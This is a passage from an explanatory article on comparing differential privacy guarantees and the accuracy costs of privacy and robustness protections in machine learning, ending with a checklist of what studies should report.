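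Privacy guarantees are harder to compare because ε has no fixed meaning without δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that, with Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They propose reporting μ, the measure PrivTab's developers used, because a smaller μ always means stronger privacy. In this example, μ is 1.26 for the first guarantee and 1.31 for the second.

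The same conversion narrows the difference between the privacy guarantees of VaultGemma and the CIFAR-10 network. VaultGemma has twice the ε but a far smaller δ, about 10⁻¹⁰ compared with 10⁻⁵. If both behaved like a single addition of Gaussian noise, μ would be about 0.33 for VaultGemma and 0.27 for the CIFAR-10 network.

That figure for VaultGemma is only a guide. Gomez and colleagues found that μ describes DP-SGD almost perfectly when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps, but VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614. Developers should therefore calculate μ from the full training settings, not from a single published pair of ε and δ, because some procedures that satisfy such a pair have no finite μ.

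The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Many studies compare datasets that differ by adding or removing one record, which changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most the clipping limit C. *VaultGemma* uses "zeroing-out", which replaces a record with one that contributes nothing, so the maximum change is also C. Alrawajfeh and colleagues replace one real record with another. The old and new gradients can point in opposite directions, so the sum can change by up to 2C. A model trained with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition may therefore have an ε of about 2 under the replacement definition.

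Even with the same definition, the choice of accountant can change the reported ε severalfold, as Abadi and colleagues found.

### A person with many records

Suppose a patient has ten X-rays in a training set, and the guarantee is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each image. Applying the definition ten times, once for each X-ray, gives the guarantee for the patient:

- ε = 10 × 1 = 10
- δ = 10⁻⁵ × (1 + e + e² + … + e⁹) ≈ 0.13

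A δ of 0.13 is far too large for a useful guarantee. The calculation with μ gives a less pessimistic result, but the protection is still weak. If μ is 0.27 for one X-ray, it is at most 2.7 for ten. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 55% of the time about whether one X-ray was in the data, but up to 91% of the time about whether all ten were.

NIST's definition of *event-level privacy* covers guarantees whose unit is a single event, such as one transaction or one row. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* points out that a guarantee is harder to interpret when its unit doesn't correspond to a person.

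To protect each patient at ε = 1, a developer could add up the gradients from all of that patient's X-rays and clip the total to length C. If every patient had ten X-rays, the largest possible sum of gradients across the dataset would be a tenth of what it is when each X-ray's gradient is clipped separately. The noise would stay the same, so accuracy would probably fall. A study that protects individual images can therefore report a smaller accuracy loss than one that protects patients, even with the same data and the same ε.

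### The privacy cost of tuning

Developers usually train a model many times with different settings and keep the best version, but the choice of settings can itself reveal private data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 points and tuned how heavily it penalised mistakes. Adding eight outliers changed the best setting, so someone who saw only that setting could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

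Making every training run private doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one person's record can multiply the chance that a run gets a poor score by e^ε. If the developer does m runs and keeps the best, the result is poor only when all m runs are poor, and the record can multiply the chance of that by e^(mε). Ten runs at ε = 1 each can therefore have a combined ε of 10.

Papernot and Steinke reduce the privacy loss from tuning by randomly choosing the number of runs and the settings for each. When δ = 0, the total is 2ε or 3ε, depending on how the number of runs is drawn, however many runs the developer expects to do. With Gaussian noise, the total grows slowly with the expected number of runs. However, the search may stop after a single run, which is the most likely number under both the 2ε and 3ε methods.

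They conclude that counting the search may double or triple the privacy parameter, ε. In De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, going from ε = 1 to ε = 2 raises accuracy by almost ten points, so ignoring a doubling of ε could understate the accuracy loss by that much.

Researchers have found several ways to lower the cost:

- Tuning on public data costs no privacy, but the data must resemble the private data.
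- Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, tune on a random part of the private data and adjust the settings for the full dataset, which reduces both the privacy loss and the computation.
- Wang and colleagues, who tune a small model and convert its learning rate for a large one, need no private data for the conversion. Any search on private data still counts towards the total.

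Alrawajfeh and colleagues included the choice of learning rate in the privacy budget for the two models they compared with PrivTab. Of a total of μ = 0.4, they used 0.2 to choose the learning rate, which left √(0.4² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 for the final training run. De and colleagues' results do not account for the privacy budget used in tuning.

### Other errors in measured costs

Testing with a weak attack doesn't change the clean accuracy gap, but it makes the protection look better than it is. For example, a developer who tested the ordinary TabTransformer on the phishing dataset with only the older gradient attack would have concluded that the network was already robust and that its robustness came with no loss of accuracy.

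Poor tuning of the ordinary model makes the accuracy loss from protection look too small, and poor tuning of the protected model makes it look too large. Mokhtari and colleagues searched for the best clipping norm but kept the learning rate at a default value and trained for 20 passes, so a better-tuned private model might keep more than 58% of the advantage on EyePACS. Changing one setting at a time can also mislead, because raising the clipping norm alone makes the updates larger too. Ponomareva and colleagues report that a private image classifier's accuracy stays about the same over a wide range if the clipping norm rises and the learning rate falls by the same factor.

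A comparison can understate the accuracy loss if the protected model is trained with more computation than the unprotected one. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, and differentially private training usually works best with larger batches and more passes over the data. With the same computation, an unprotected model might be larger or better trained, which would widen the accuracy gap.

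### What a study should report

Bunzel found that robustness papers rarely report the accuracy of an unprotected model, and recommends that they always do. For privacy, NIST points out that a lack of standards makes it hard to judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database. In March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

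For others to compare its costs, a study should report:

- **Scores:** the protected model, an unprotected model with the same architecture and data, the best available unprotected model, and simple guessing, with the variation between training runs
- **Groups:** the loss for the worst-off class or group as well as the average
- **Robustness:** the norm, the radius, the attacks, and robust accuracy with and without protection
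- **Privacy:** ε and δ, μ where it fits, the privacy unit, the most records one person can contribute, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the accountant, how training selects batches, and any public data
- **Tuning:** the number of runs for each model, the data used to choose settings, and the privacy guarantee with and without the search
- **Computation:** the amount used to train and tune each model
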